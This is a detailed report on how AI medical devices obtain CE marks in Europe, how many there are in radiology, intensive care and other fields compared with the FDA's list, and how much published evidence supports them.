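# CE-marked AI medical devices in Europe: how many there are, what they do and what evidence supports them

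## How AI devices get a CE mark and how they can be traced

An AI medical device is a medical device that consists of, or contains, software built with machine learning. Some mark suspected fractures on an X-ray, while others measure brain volume on an MRI scan or estimate a child's bone age from an image of the hand. Before selling one in the European Union, a manufacturer must put a CE mark on it to show that it meets EU requirements. Those requirements come from two 2017 regulations that replaced looser directives. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied to new products since May 2021, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue.

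The CE mark does not show whether a device uses AI, and no European authority publishes a list of the devices that do. Most information about this market comes from lists that researchers and companies have compiled, mainly for radiology.

### From intended use to CE mark

The route to market for software that flags abnormal chest X-rays starts with the intended use statement, the manufacturer's formal description of what the device is for, which patients it is for and who should use it. The wording matters because the risks depend on how the software is used. Software that moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's queue carries different risks from software that reports an image as normal with no radiologist involved, even if both run the same algorithm.

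A device's intended use determines its risk class, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class for software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is class IIa, unless those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery (IIb), or to death or irreversible harm (III). Software that monitors physiological processes is also class IIa, or IIb if a change in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I.

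Similar products can be in different classes. Grand Challenge's *Radiology*, a May 2025 copy of an online product list called the Health AI Register, lists two chest X-ray products that screen for tuberculosis, qXR and CAD4TB, as class IIb. It lists ChestView, which highlights lesions and helps clinicians triage cases, as class IIa. The difference may be because a missed case of tuberculosis can do serious harm, but manufacturers do not have to publish their reasoning.

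The manufacturer then assembles a technical file. It contains a description of the software and its versions, an analysis of the risks and how the design reduces them, the test results, the instructions for use and the clinical evaluation. EU guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. The manufacturer has to show that the findings the software is meant to detect are related to the patient's condition, that the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and that its output is accurate in the intended patients and settings. This does not necessarily require a new trial. For chest X-ray software, the manufacturer may rely on published literature, data from an equivalent device, or tests with stored images that radiologists have already read.

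For devices in class IIa and above, this work is checked by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. There are roughly fifty for the MDR, many of them private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews its technical files, though in classes IIa and IIb it generally reviews only a sample of them. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most five years. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, followed by the notified body's four-digit number. After that, the manufacturer must keep collecting data on how the device performs in use.

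### What Rule 11 changed

A manufacturer of class I software signs the declaration of conformity itself, without assessment by a notified body. Much software qualified for this under the 1993 Medical Device Directive, which put a program in class I unless a more specific rule applied. BoneXpert, which reads bone age from hand X-rays, is still listed as class I under the directive in the May 2025 copy of the register. Under Rule 11, nearly all diagnostic AI needs assessment by a notified body. This includes the chest X-ray software, however modest the manufacturer's claims for it.

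SmartHealth (2022), a Dutch news site, reported that only 17% of radiology AI products complied with the MDR a year after it took effect, by the register's count. Kicky van Leeuwen, the register's founder, warned that at this pace half of the CE-marked products would miss the deadline, then two years away. EU legislators extended the deadline in 2023. Certificates under the old directives can now remain valid until 31 December 2027 for class III devices and many class IIb implants, and until 31 December 2028 for devices in lower classes. The 2028 date also applies to software that its maker declared to be class I before 26 May 2021 and that now needs a notified body.

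The extension applies only if the manufacturer applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024, signed an agreement with it by 26 September 2024, and does not significantly change the device's design or intended purpose. The last condition is a burden for manufacturers of AI products, who often want to retrain a model or add findings. Until the extension ends, two products may carry the same mark even though a notified body checked one under the MDR and only the manufacturer checked the other.

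In the United States, a single agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorises devices by three routes. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices. Radiology products use the novel routes less than other specialties do, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) offers a plausible reason: the FDA authorised the first radiology product on its AI list in 1998, so later ones have had many predicates to cite. Authorisation in the United States or Europe does not imply the same permitted use in the other. According to the register, for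 example, qXR's 510(k) clearance covers only a narrower function.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The chest X-ray software therefore counts as high-risk, and its maker will have to meet requirements on training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, gives manufacturers until 2 August 2028. The Commission's separate proposal of 16 December 2025 to revise the MDR and IVDR could matter more. It would move both regulations out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly, and leave the Commission to bring such requirements into device law. According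 to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (2026), it would also relax classification for certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification. Any AI device that dropped to class I as a result would need no notified body and would also lose its high-risk status. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The revision is not yet law; Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported on 25 November 2026 that Parliament would vote on it in December.

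### Why there is no official list

No single body knows which devices contain AI, and anyone compiling a European list would need that information. Each notified body certifies only its own clients, and makers of class I software don't need one. The clinical evidence that the MDR requires for every device would help, but it is confidential, as *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) points out. The European Medical Device Nomenclature, the EU's catalogue of device codes, has no code for AI either.

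Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, ran into these obstacles while searching European, Australian and American databases for AI products in eye care and for adverse events. They then looked at databases elsewhere, 20 in all as of May 2025, and describe four problems:

- Search functions are poor. Most databases have no proper keyword search, and the advanced options often call for a product code or registration number that an outsider does not have.
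- Most databases do not tag devices as AI. The FDA gets round this with a list that it curates by hand, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear, and Ong and colleagues doubted that some of the devices belonged on it.
- Little information is public. Few agencies publish anything about the clinical studies behind an approval, and the British register does not even disclose device names.
- Approvals, adverse events and recalls sit in separate databases, each with its own structure and terms.

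They worked around this by starting from products they already knew, looking up those products' codes in each database, and screening everything else under the same codes. This works if the searcher knows at least one product of the right kind, but can otherwise miss a category. Two of the nine authors work for Hardian Health, whose search tool, HaRi, is among the efforts to fill the gap that the article describes, which is a reason for caution about how it presents such tools. Their affiliation matters less for the four problems, because readers can confirm most of them in the databases.

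### What EUDAMED now shows

Since that survey, four of the six modules of EUDAMED, the Commission's database of medical devices, have become mandatory. They cover registration of manufacturers and other companies, registration of devices, notified bodies and certificates, and market surveillance. The EU first planned to make EUDAMED mandatory only once all six modules worked, but after long delays legislators decided in 2024 to phase it in module by module. The requirement to use the first four took effect on 28 May 2026.

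HPRA's *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must register a new device before they place the first unit on the market. They had until 28 November 2026 to register devices already on the market before 28 May 2026, including those with certificates under the old directives. MDR and IVDR certificates issued before 28 May 2026 need not be in the database until 28 May 2027, so EUDAMED should now hold most devices on sale but may lack many of their certificates for some months.

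A hospital can now look up a named product in EUDAMED and see its manufacturer, its risk class and, once the notified body has entered it, its certificate. When registration was still voluntary, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 class IIb radiology products and found no EUDAMED entry for CAD4TB or for Annalise Enterprise CXR, which searches chest X-rays for 124 findings. Outsiders often had to rely on manufacturers' own statements. Qure.ai, the maker of qXR, for example, announced its MDR certification in Imaging Technology News.

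The market surveillance module is for authorities only, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian regulator BASG. Two modules are still missing, one for clinical investigations and performance studies and one for vigilance, meaning incident reports. A search still has to start from a name, because nothing in EUDAMED marks a device as AI, but product names change between countries and over time. Companies also change hands. DeepHealth acquired Aidence and Quantib, two Dutch makers of radiology AI, in 2022 and more recently bought Kheiron and iCAD (van Leeuwen, *Radiologie-AI anno 2025*, 2025). The AI Act will create another public database, but the duty to register there applies to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and not to systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices.

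Several organisations have built tools to fill parts of the gap. BEUDAMED, from the company OpenRegulatory, searches EUDAMED's data through a single text field, which is quicker than using EUDAMED itself but adds no information. Its page *GE Medical Systems SCS* lists 564 devices and 12 certificates for a company that represents foreign manufacturers in the EU, but these totals don't show how many of the devices use AI. HaRi combines European, British, Canadian and American databases. Its AI list, Hardian Health's *FDA-listed AI/ML-enabled medical devices*, starts from the FDA's list and adds British and EU registrations, so it omits products sold only in Europe. The Royal College of Radiologists in London invites clinicians to record the AI products in their departments, which indicates what the British health service uses but not what is certified in the EU.

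### The Health AI Register

The most complete European list covers only radiology. A group at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen launched the list, AI for Radiology, in March 2020. Bram van Ginneken, who led the group, told AuntMinnieEurope (*New website aims to help radiologists find AI software*) that existing overviews were incomplete and that companies' websites were not always accurate or up to date. Van Leeuwen, then a doctoral student, ran the project. She wanted to help radiologists distinguish products with regulatory clearance from those that had well-designed web pages but were still in development.

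The register lists AI software for clinical radiology that has a CE mark. Vendors can ask to have missing products added. Vendors also supply most of the data. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) describes an overview built on their specifications, with fields for task, body area, type of image, regulatory status, deployment and pricing. Each entry also gives the risk class, the law that applies (MDR or the old directive, MDD) and the FDA status. Two more fields show where the information came from and whether the register's staff have verified the certificate. The following entries come from the May 2025 copy.

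| Product | Task | Class and law | Source of information | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | Detects abnormal chest X-rays, screens for tuberculosis | IIb, MDR | Vendor | Yes |
| CAD4TB | Scores tuberculosis risk on chest X-rays | IIb, MDR | Vendor | Yes |
| ChestView | Detects and localises lesions on chest X-rays | IIa, MDR | Vendor | No |
| BoneXpert | Estimates bone age from hand X-rays | I, MDD | Vendor | Yes |
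| MRCP+ | Measures the bile ducts on MRI | Unknown | Public | No |

Unlike a trade catalogue, the register lets readers see, in the last two columns, which entries rest on a vendor's statement alone. These columns also show a limit of the register, which lists ChestView and MRCP+ as CE-marked although its staff had not verified their certificates.

Romion Health, a Utrecht consultancy that van Leeuwen runs with Stephan Romeijn, now maintains the register. The firm advises hospitals on buying AI, and in August 2025 it became a partner of deepc, a Munich company that sells a platform on which hospitals run AI products from many vendors. In announcing the partnership, deepc (2025) stressed that Romion remains independent. Still, the main public source on this market belongs to a firm that makes money in it, and van Leeuwen is also the senior author of Antonissen and colleagues' review of the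 evidence, which used the register to identify products.

The May 2025 copy of the register lists 244 products. *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*, a review from July 2025, gives 213, probably from an earlier visit. It also wrongly calls the register "official". Van Leeuwen wrote later in 2025 that the number of CE-marked products was still rising slowly while the number of active companies was falling.

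Researchers who use the register often apply narrower rules. Antonissen and colleagues kept 173 products from the March 2023 version. They included only machine-learning tools for image analysis that were not tied to one vendor's equipment, and excluded multi-task software suites and cardiac ultrasound. The rule about vendors excludes AI that a manufacturer has built into its own scanners. It would leave out a large share of the FDA's list, where 399 of the 1,614 entries fall under the codes for imaging systems such as CT, MRI and ultrasound machines. The AI in these systems typically sharpens the image or helps to position the patient, and does not produce a separate diagnosis.

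## How many devices there are and what they do

The widest count of AI devices in Europe dates from before the MDR. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, looked for all machine learning devices that obtained a CE mark or FDA authorisation between January 2015 and March 2020. They found 240 in Europe and 222 in the United States, including 124 that were in both groups. They also asked whether Europe was letting such devices through too easily. Later European counts cover single fields, mainly radiology and intensive care.

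### The 2021 comparison with the United States

To find US devices, the three Zurich researchers read all 345 De Novo and premarket approval entries. They searched the 15,908 510(k) entries, which were too many to read, for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network". Europe had no equivalent database, so they searched national ones in Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Belgium and the UK, in each country's language, then the news archive Factiva, and finally manufacturers' websites and other online sources. When a company described its product only as "intelligent" or "automated", they asked the company what that meant. They excluded any device they still could not classify, and any European device whose CE mark or registration they could not date.

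The researchers found 202 of the 222 American devices (91%) in device databases, but only 150 of the 240 European ones (63%). They found another 52 European devices in news articles and 38 in online sources. The search could easily have missed products with little publicity, so the true European number was probably higher. The American count had gaps too. The FDA's document on SnoreSounds describes software that helps to evaluate snoring and doesn't mention AI, and the researchers learned only from a news item that it uses neural networks.

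| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CE-marked devices | 13 | 27 | 26 | 55 | 100 | 19 |
| New FDA-authorised devices | 9 | 13 | 32 | 67 | 77 | 24 |

Of the European devices, 85 (more than a third) were in class I, where manufacturers generally certify their own products. Another 95 were in class IIa, 28 in IIb and 2 in III. Eleven were in vitro diagnostics, and the class of the other 19 is unknown. Devices in classes IIa and IIb undergo outside review, as do those on the 510(k) route. Kayser-Bril was therefore too harsh in writing, in an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch called *Medical devices using AI/ML are poorly regulated*, that manufacturers had to demonstrate safety and effectiveness in only five of 462 approvals. Those five are the two class III devices and three that took the premarket approval route. Class III is also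 not a reliable guide to which software is riskiest. Both class III products process heart scans, and a similar product, Cardio AI from the Californian company Arterys, reached the American market through a 510(k).

Manufacturers based in England had more class I devices than expected by chance. Muehlematter and colleagues suggested that notified bodies apply different standards, but these bodies don't review most class I devices. The manufacturers' own interpretation of the rules seems a likelier cause.

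Radiology accounted for 126 of the European devices (53%), followed by general hospital use (30), cardiology (24), neurology (19), eye care (12) and pathology (9). The American group had 129 radiology devices (58%) and 40 in cardiology (18%, misprinted in the paper as 58%). Radiology departments already hold large collections of digital images that developers can use, and the volume of images has grown faster than the number of people trained to read them. Most European devices were intended for health professionals, but 44 were for patients to use themselves. Small companies made 80% of the European devices.

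The two markets had 338 distinct devices between them (222 + 240 − 124), and the 124 devices in both markets made up about 37% of these. The paper gives 27% because it divides 124 by 462, a total that counts each shared device twice. Large companies made 31% of the shared devices but less than a tenth of those authorised in only one market.

### Why the CE mark often came first

Of the 124 devices with both a CE mark and FDA authorisation, 80 got the CE mark first. For the 116 that took the 510(k) route, the CE mark came a median of 137 days earlier. The gap was 166 days after adjustment for the manufacturer's country and size, the specialty, the intended user and the FDA route. The five De Novo devices had a similar gap of 117 days, while the three premarket approval devices received FDA authorisation first, by a median of 18 days.

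Muehlematter and colleagues suggested that one possible reason was Europe's "relatively less rigorous" and decentralised evaluation. They cited an FDA report on 12 devices that only Europe had approved and that later proved unsafe or ineffective. The report covered medical devices in general, so it is weak evidence about software, and the researchers wrote that the question needed more analysis.

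The main difficulty is that the dates record when a company got permission, not when it applied. A company that files in Europe in January and in the United States in June will show a five-month gap even if both reviews take equally long. Companies may also start with the market they know best, and about two-thirds of the shared devices came from manufacturers outside the United States. Adjusting for the manufacturer's country did not shrink the gap, so this cannot be the whole explanation, but the adjustment is imprecise because several countries contributed only five devices each.

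Self-certification is the closest match to the researchers' explanation for Europe's lead. Under the old directive, the maker of a class I device could apply the CE mark as soon as its own paperwork was ready, while the same product might need a 510(k) in the United States. If class I devices account for most of Europe's lead, the cause was the directive's classification rule, not lenient notified bodies. The adjusted analysis included the American route but not the European risk class, so it cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Under Rule 11, most diagnostic AI no longer qualifies for class I.

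The sample also leaves out 116 devices found only in Europe and 98 found only in the United States. A product with a CE mark from 2019 and FDA clearance from 2021 would count as European only, so the sample misses the longest gaps between CE marking and FDA clearance. The patchy European search adds uncertainty, because a device already known from the FDA's records is easier to trace in Europe than one with no American counterpart.

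The order in which regulators approve a device reveals little about how strict they are. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) matched 71 Australian listings to American ones and found that 56 had appeared on the FDA's list first. Companies have good reason to go to Australia later even if its regulator is no stricter than the FDA, because the market is smaller and the regulator can accept FDA or EU approval as evidence. Companies can also go to the United States before Europe. Median Technologies received FDA clearance for its lung cancer screening software, eyonis LCS, in February 2026 and a class IIb CE mark afterwards, according to AuntMinnie's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software*.

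### Radiology since 2020

Radiology is the only field where researchers have repeated a European count using much the same method. Van Leeuwen and colleagues counted 100 CE-marked products in April 2020, and Antonissen and colleagues counted 173 from 90 vendors in March 2023. Of the original 100, 13 had left the market or the Health AI Register by 2023, and companies had merged six others into four larger products. That left 85, so 88 of the 173 were new to the count.

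The 2020 products break down as follows. The figures do not add up to 100 because only the main groups appear.

| Grouped by | Main groups in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Part of the body | Brain and nervous system 38, chest 31, breast 12, muscles and bones 11 |
| Type of image | CT 37, MRI 25, X-ray 22 |
| Task | Quantification 33 |

Quantification means measuring something or outlining a region, such as a part of the brain. Neuroimaging was still the largest group in 2023, and many of its products do this. Most products in the 2020 count handled one task, and only seven vendors covered more than one part of the body. A hospital that wanted AI for several kinds of scan therefore had to deal with several companies.

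In 2020, 32 of the 100 products were in class I, 53 were in class IIa, and the class of the rest was unknown. Some programs that look for a blocked large artery in the brain were in class I and others in class IIa. Fifty-one of the products had FDA clearance, a share similar to that in the 2021 comparison, where Muehlematter and colleagues found that 52% of the European devices had it.

The number of new radiology products rose from 33 in 2019 to a peak of 44 in 2020, then fell to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues suggest that the fall was caused by a saturated market, which put investors off, and by the MDR, which made certification slower and more expensive. The timing fits the MDR explanation, because companies had a strong incentive to get products certified under the old directive before May 2021, which would have raised the 2020 figure and left fewer launches for later.

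American figures also suggest that the MDR caused the slowdown in Europe. The FDA authorised 114 AI devices in 2020, 130 in 2021 and 163 in 2022 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). If investors had simply lost interest in medical AI, authorisations would probably have slowed in the US too. The comparison is rough because the American figures cover all specialties and include scanners and updated versions of older products.

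Delays in listing probably explain some of the European fall, but not all of it. The register depends on vendors to report many products, so some that got a CE mark late in 2022 may not have been listed by March 2023. The FDA's list has delays too. Rowe and colleagues counted 1,357 entries on 5 January 2026, but *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, which used a copy from 1 March, includes 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025. At least 73 of those devices, about 5%, were therefore missing in January. The European register's delays may be longer, but even if it had missed two of every three products from 2022, the true number would have been 12, half the figure for 2021.

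### Intensive care

In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) identified 36 AI devices for intensive care on the market in mid-2025. Nine were available only in the EU, 21 only in the United States and six in both.

For the American devices, the researchers searched the documents behind the FDA's AI list for terms such as "critical care" and "sepsis", then checked the results by hand. EUDAMED does not hold full descriptions or intended use statements, so they could not search it the same way. Instead, they looked up each American device in EUDAMED, and on its maker's website if the database had no entry. To find products sold only in Europe, they went through 29 scientific papers and 166 Google results, and relied on manufacturers' websites to learn what each device was for. They warn that they may have missed European devices.

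Prediction was the most common function, performed by 13 of the 36 devices. Pacmed Critical, for example, estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. Fifteen devices use physiological signals such as heart traces and vital signs, nine use health records and nine analyse images. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 1,016 authorisations across the FDA's whole list found that 84% of devices used images and only 1.5% made predictions.

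Of the 15 devices available in the EU, ten were in class IIa, two in class IIb and one in class I. The class of the other two was unknown. The share in class I was small, as expected after Rule 11, but 15 devices are too few to show that the rule was the cause. The United States was ahead of the EU in this field. The first device, Visensia, which combines several vital signs into a single index, was cleared there in 2008 and reached the EU in 2010. New authorisations then resumed in 2018 in the United States and in 2021 in the EU.

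The American lead of 27 devices to 15 is partly due to how Freyer and colleagues counted devices. They list two versions of CLEWICU, which predicts when a patient's circulation will become unstable, as separate American devices. They also list two versions of the Swoop portable MRI scanner, one as available in both markets and the other as available only in the United States.

### Why the American total is so much larger

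By Mesko's count, the FDA's list had reached 1,614 entries by September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. The Health AI Register had 244 products in May 2025. The two lists count different things, so the roughly fivefold difference in radiology may not reflect the relative sizes of the American and European markets.

The FDA lists authorisations, so a product can appear again each time the FDA clears a new version. Rowe and colleagues merged listings that shared a manufacturer and product name, which cut the January 2026 total by 22%, from 1,357 to 1,063. The FDA also includes scanners with built-in AI, which the European radiology counts leave out. Its list goes back to 1995, whereas Antonissen and colleagues removed products no longer for sale.

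Other differences make the American total smaller. European counts include class I software, but the FDA's AI list contains no class I devices, most of which are exempt from premarket notification in the United States. American law also excludes many administrative and decision support programs from its definition of a medical device. One example from the intensive care study is aiOS, a platform for running other AI products, which has a class I CE mark but no American authorisation. Muehlematter and colleagues applied one definition to both markets and found slightly more devices in Europe, but nobody appears to have repeated that comparison across all specialties.

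No count of AI devices drawn from EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, appears to have been published in 2026. MedDeviceGuide's *EUDAMED at Scale* analysed 1,292,737 device records extracted in March 2026, but these cover every kind of medical device and do not identify which ones use AI.

### Newer kinds of product

Most of the radiology products in these counts assist a radiologist, who still reads every image. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without any radiologist reading it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the software is certified as class IIb under the MDR and only for organised screening programmes, not for women with symptoms. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening. When the software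 is used this way, at least one radiologist must still read every examination that it does not classify as clearly normal.

Vara's earlier product "aids in assessing" breast images, according to its entry in the Grand Challenge register. The company later obtained a CE mark for independent second reading, and then one for software that reports normal mammograms on its own. The earlier product was already in class IIb, so a count by risk class would not show the change from assisting a radiologist to replacing one for some examinations.

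Vara attributes the new certificate largely to ATMON, a system that monitors each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate (how often women are called back for more tests). If the values move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. Vara presents this as its way of meeting the AI Act's requirement for human oversight, which does not yet apply to medical devices. The company's large German study tested a different use, in which AI supported radiologists' reading, as MedTech Dive also reported. Use of the new mode will depend on national screening guidelines, and Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

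Qure.ai, the maker of qXR, announced another class IIb certificate that month, for a decision support system called Aira. According to the announcement, *Qure.ai's Clinical Decision Support System Aira* (2026), Aira keeps records, automates workflows, analyses patient records and supports clinical decisions under one CE mark. Its scope is much broader than that of radiology products, which typically perform a single task.

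According to a release carried by Zawya, Aira was built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, when Qure.ai launched it in 2025. Mesko reports that the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI or large language models by September 2026, so if the certified version of Aira still uses large language models, it differs from every device on the FDA's list. Qure.ai designed Aira for primary care in emerging economies, so European clinics may not use it despite its CE mark.

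## What published studies show about the products

A hospital that wants to know how well a CE-marked AI product works usually has to rely on journal papers, because the clinical evidence behind the mark is confidential. In radiology, the share of products with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% in 2020 to 66% in 2023. Most of these papers measure how accurately the software reads images, and very few examine whether it benefits patients.

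### How the reviews graded the evidence

Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for papers on the 100 radiology products they had counted in April 2020. They searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, for the name of each vendor and product, then checked vendors' websites and asked vendors for papers. They included original, peer-reviewed papers in English that named the product or its maker and tested the software on human data that the developers had not used for training. They found 237 papers. Antonissen and colleagues used much the same method for the 173 products in their March 2023 count and found another 421.

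Both teams graded each paper by what it measured, adapting a six-level scale that Fryback and Thornbury devised for diagnostic imaging in 1991. The examples below are for software that marks lung nodules (small spots that are occasionally cancer) on CT scans.

| Level | What the study tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the software works technically and could be useful in the clinic | Does it give the same nodule the same size on two scans taken minutes apart? |
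| 2 | How accurate the software is on its own | What share of nodules does it find, and how many false marks does it make? |
| 3 | Whether it improves the diagnosis | Do radiologists find more nodules with the software than without it? |
| 4 | Whether it changes treatment or follow-up | Do doctors order fewer repeat scans or biopsies? |
| 5 | Whether patients do better | Do fewer patients die of lung cancer? |
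| 6 | Whether the benefit to society justifies the cost | How much does each extra year of healthy life cost? |

A high-level study can still be weak. A level 3 study may consist of a few radiologists rereading stored scans, while a level 2 study may follow thousands of new patients. Some products also need less evidence than others. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that evidence of accuracy may be enough for software that takes over a measurement from a radiologist, and that further trials could mainly raise its price. BoneXpert, the bone-age software, seems to fit that description, but software that influences who gets a biopsy does not.

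The search misses papers that do not name the product or its maker. It may also favour positive results. About a third of the new papers (147 of 421) came from the Health AI Register and vendors' websites, and vendors have little reason to display studies in which their product did badly.

### What changed between 2020 and 2023

The table shows the highest level of evidence that the reviewers found for each product.

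| Highest level of evidence | 2020 (100 products) | 2023 (173 products) |
|---|---|---|
| No paper | 64% | 34% |
| Levels 1–2 | 18% | 35% |
| Levels 3–6 | 18% | 31% |

In 2023, 39% of all products had only one to three papers, up from 18% in 2020. Antonissen and colleagues' supplement lists 29 new papers for the vendor Lunit and 22 for Coreline Soft, but none for 20 other vendors, including JLK, which had eight products in the count.

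The papers themselves changed less. In the next table, a vendor-independent paper has no authors, funding or disclosed interests tied to the manufacturer. In a prospective study, researchers plan the study before collecting the data. A change counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Share of papers | 2020 review (237 papers) | New in 2023 review (421 papers) | Significant change? |
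|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 3–6 | 22.4% | 23.5% | No (p = 0.81) |
| Vendor-independent | 48.9% | 44.7% | No (p = 0.29) |
| Prospective | 19.0% | 15.7% | No (p = 0.28) |
| Data from several centres | 30.0% | 40.9% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Data from several countries | 14.8% | 10.5% | No (p = 0.10) |
| Scanners from several manufacturers | 24.9% | 33.7% | Yes (p = 0.02) |

The growth in multicentre data is welcome because software can perform worse on scans from a hospital whose equipment and patients differ from those in the software's training data. The apparent fall in the share of vendor-independent papers could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 4. The number of such papers rose from 116 in the first batch to 188 in the second.

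More products reached levels 3 to 6 because there were more papers, although the share of papers at those levels hardly changed. The first review found 53 such papers and the second found 99 more, so more products had at least one. Few of these papers measured effects beyond diagnosis and treatment decisions. Only nine in the first review and ten in the second measured patient outcomes (level 5). Antonissen and colleagues counted 639 papers across both reviews, after dropping 19 about discontinued products, so at most 3% measured patient outcomes.

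The 2021 review gives a higher figure for levels 3 to 6 in 2020, at 64 papers (27%). It seems to count a paper twice if it covered two levels, while the follow-up's 53 counts each paper once. The counts for each level in the follow-up's supplement also add up to 64: 37 papers at level 3, 14 at level 4, nine at level 5 and four at level 6.

### Older and newer products

Time on the market explains part of the improvement. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, and the share with evidence at levels 3 to 6 rose from 20% to 43%.

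Antonissen and colleagues do not give separate figures for the 88 newly listed products, but their percentages allow an estimate. About 114 of the 173 products (66%) had a paper, including about 69 of the 85 older products (81%). That leaves about 45 of the 88 new ones, or half. The same calculation for levels 3 to 6 gives about 17 of the 88, or a fifth. Both estimates use rounded figures and could be off by a product or two.

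By this estimate, about 51% of the newly listed products had a paper, compared with 36% of the 2020 products, but the share with evidence above level 2 was almost the same (about 19% compared with 18%). This may be because companies now publish an accuracy study around launch, while studies of clinical use still take years. The comparison is imperfect because some newly listed products were not new. For example, NeuroQuant MS has been on the market since 2006 and TBS iNsight since 2012.

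The amount of evidence also varies by body part. Most products for brain imaging, the largest group, had no papers or only papers at levels 1 and 2. Many of these products take measurements, and it is hard to trace a patient's outcome back to a measurement. Chest imaging had the most products with evidence at levels 3 to 6.

### Narrower reviews

Reviews of smaller groups of products have found similar gaps.

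| Field | Products | Products with no publication | Studies | Vendor-independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT | 16 | 6 (38%) | 60 | 27 (45%) |
| Brain haemorrhage on CT | 11 | 2 (18%) | 19 | Not reported |
| Eye imaging | 36 | 7 (19%) | 131 | 49 or 50 (37% or 38%) |
| Digital pathology | 26 | 11 (42%) | 23 | 4 (17%) |

In the most recent review, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026) looked at CE-marked products on the market in January 2025 and graded their evidence on the same six levels. Of the 60 studies, 42 measured the accuracy of the software on its own and 15 measured its effect on radiologists' diagnoses. One examined treatment or follow-up, and none examined patient outcomes or costs. Only four tested the software prospectively, and 24 used scans from lung cancer screening.

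Germany has nevertheless required computer-assisted detection for all lung screening scans since 2024. Antonissen and colleagues note that many European screening programmes are still pilots or have just begun, so researchers have had few chances to run long studies in them. They also cite an earlier systematic review in which AI helped readers find more cancers but often caused more false alarms.

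Romion Health, which runs the register, reviewed 19 publications on AI software for brain haemorrhage in a conference poster, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Momentum builds for AI use in intracranial hemorrhage cases*. Eleven of the publications covered the same product, and only two used European data. The software's sensitivity (the share of haemorrhages it found) ranged from 87% to 98%, and its specificity (the share of scans without a haemorrhage that it correctly cleared) ranged from 84% to more than 99%. Evidence on treatment and workflow was mixed.

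*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 36 devices that analyse images of the eye, mostly to detect damage caused by diabetes. Of these, 35 had approval in the EU and three in the United States. Of the 131 studies in the review, 81 had funding or authors from the manufacturer. The other 50 were independent of the manufacturer, according to the results section, although the abstract gives 49.

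The software affected patients' care in only 11 of the 131 studies, and only one of those was a randomised trial. In that trial, patients were more likely to attend follow-up after testing with IDx-DR, sold in the United States as LumineticsCore, than after a traditional referral. Scotland and Portugal have used AI in their national diabetic eye screening programmes for over a decade, so practical experience there goes further than the trials. For most other devices, it is hard to judge whether the results apply to a particular clinic, because only 35 studies stated which version of the software they tested and only about half of the patient datasets came with the patients' ages.

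Pathology had the least evidence. In *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, Matthews, McGenity and colleagues (2024) found 26 products that analyse images of stained tissue. Manufacturers had certified 24 of them themselves under the old directive. Eleven products (42%) had a peer-reviewed external validation, meaning a test on data from a different source than the training data, which matters because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. Ten (38%) had a peer-reviewed internal validation. Including preprints, the numbers are 14 external and 13 internal. Of the 15 products with any publication, seven had obtained approval before their first publication appeared.

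### Two large studies of breast screening

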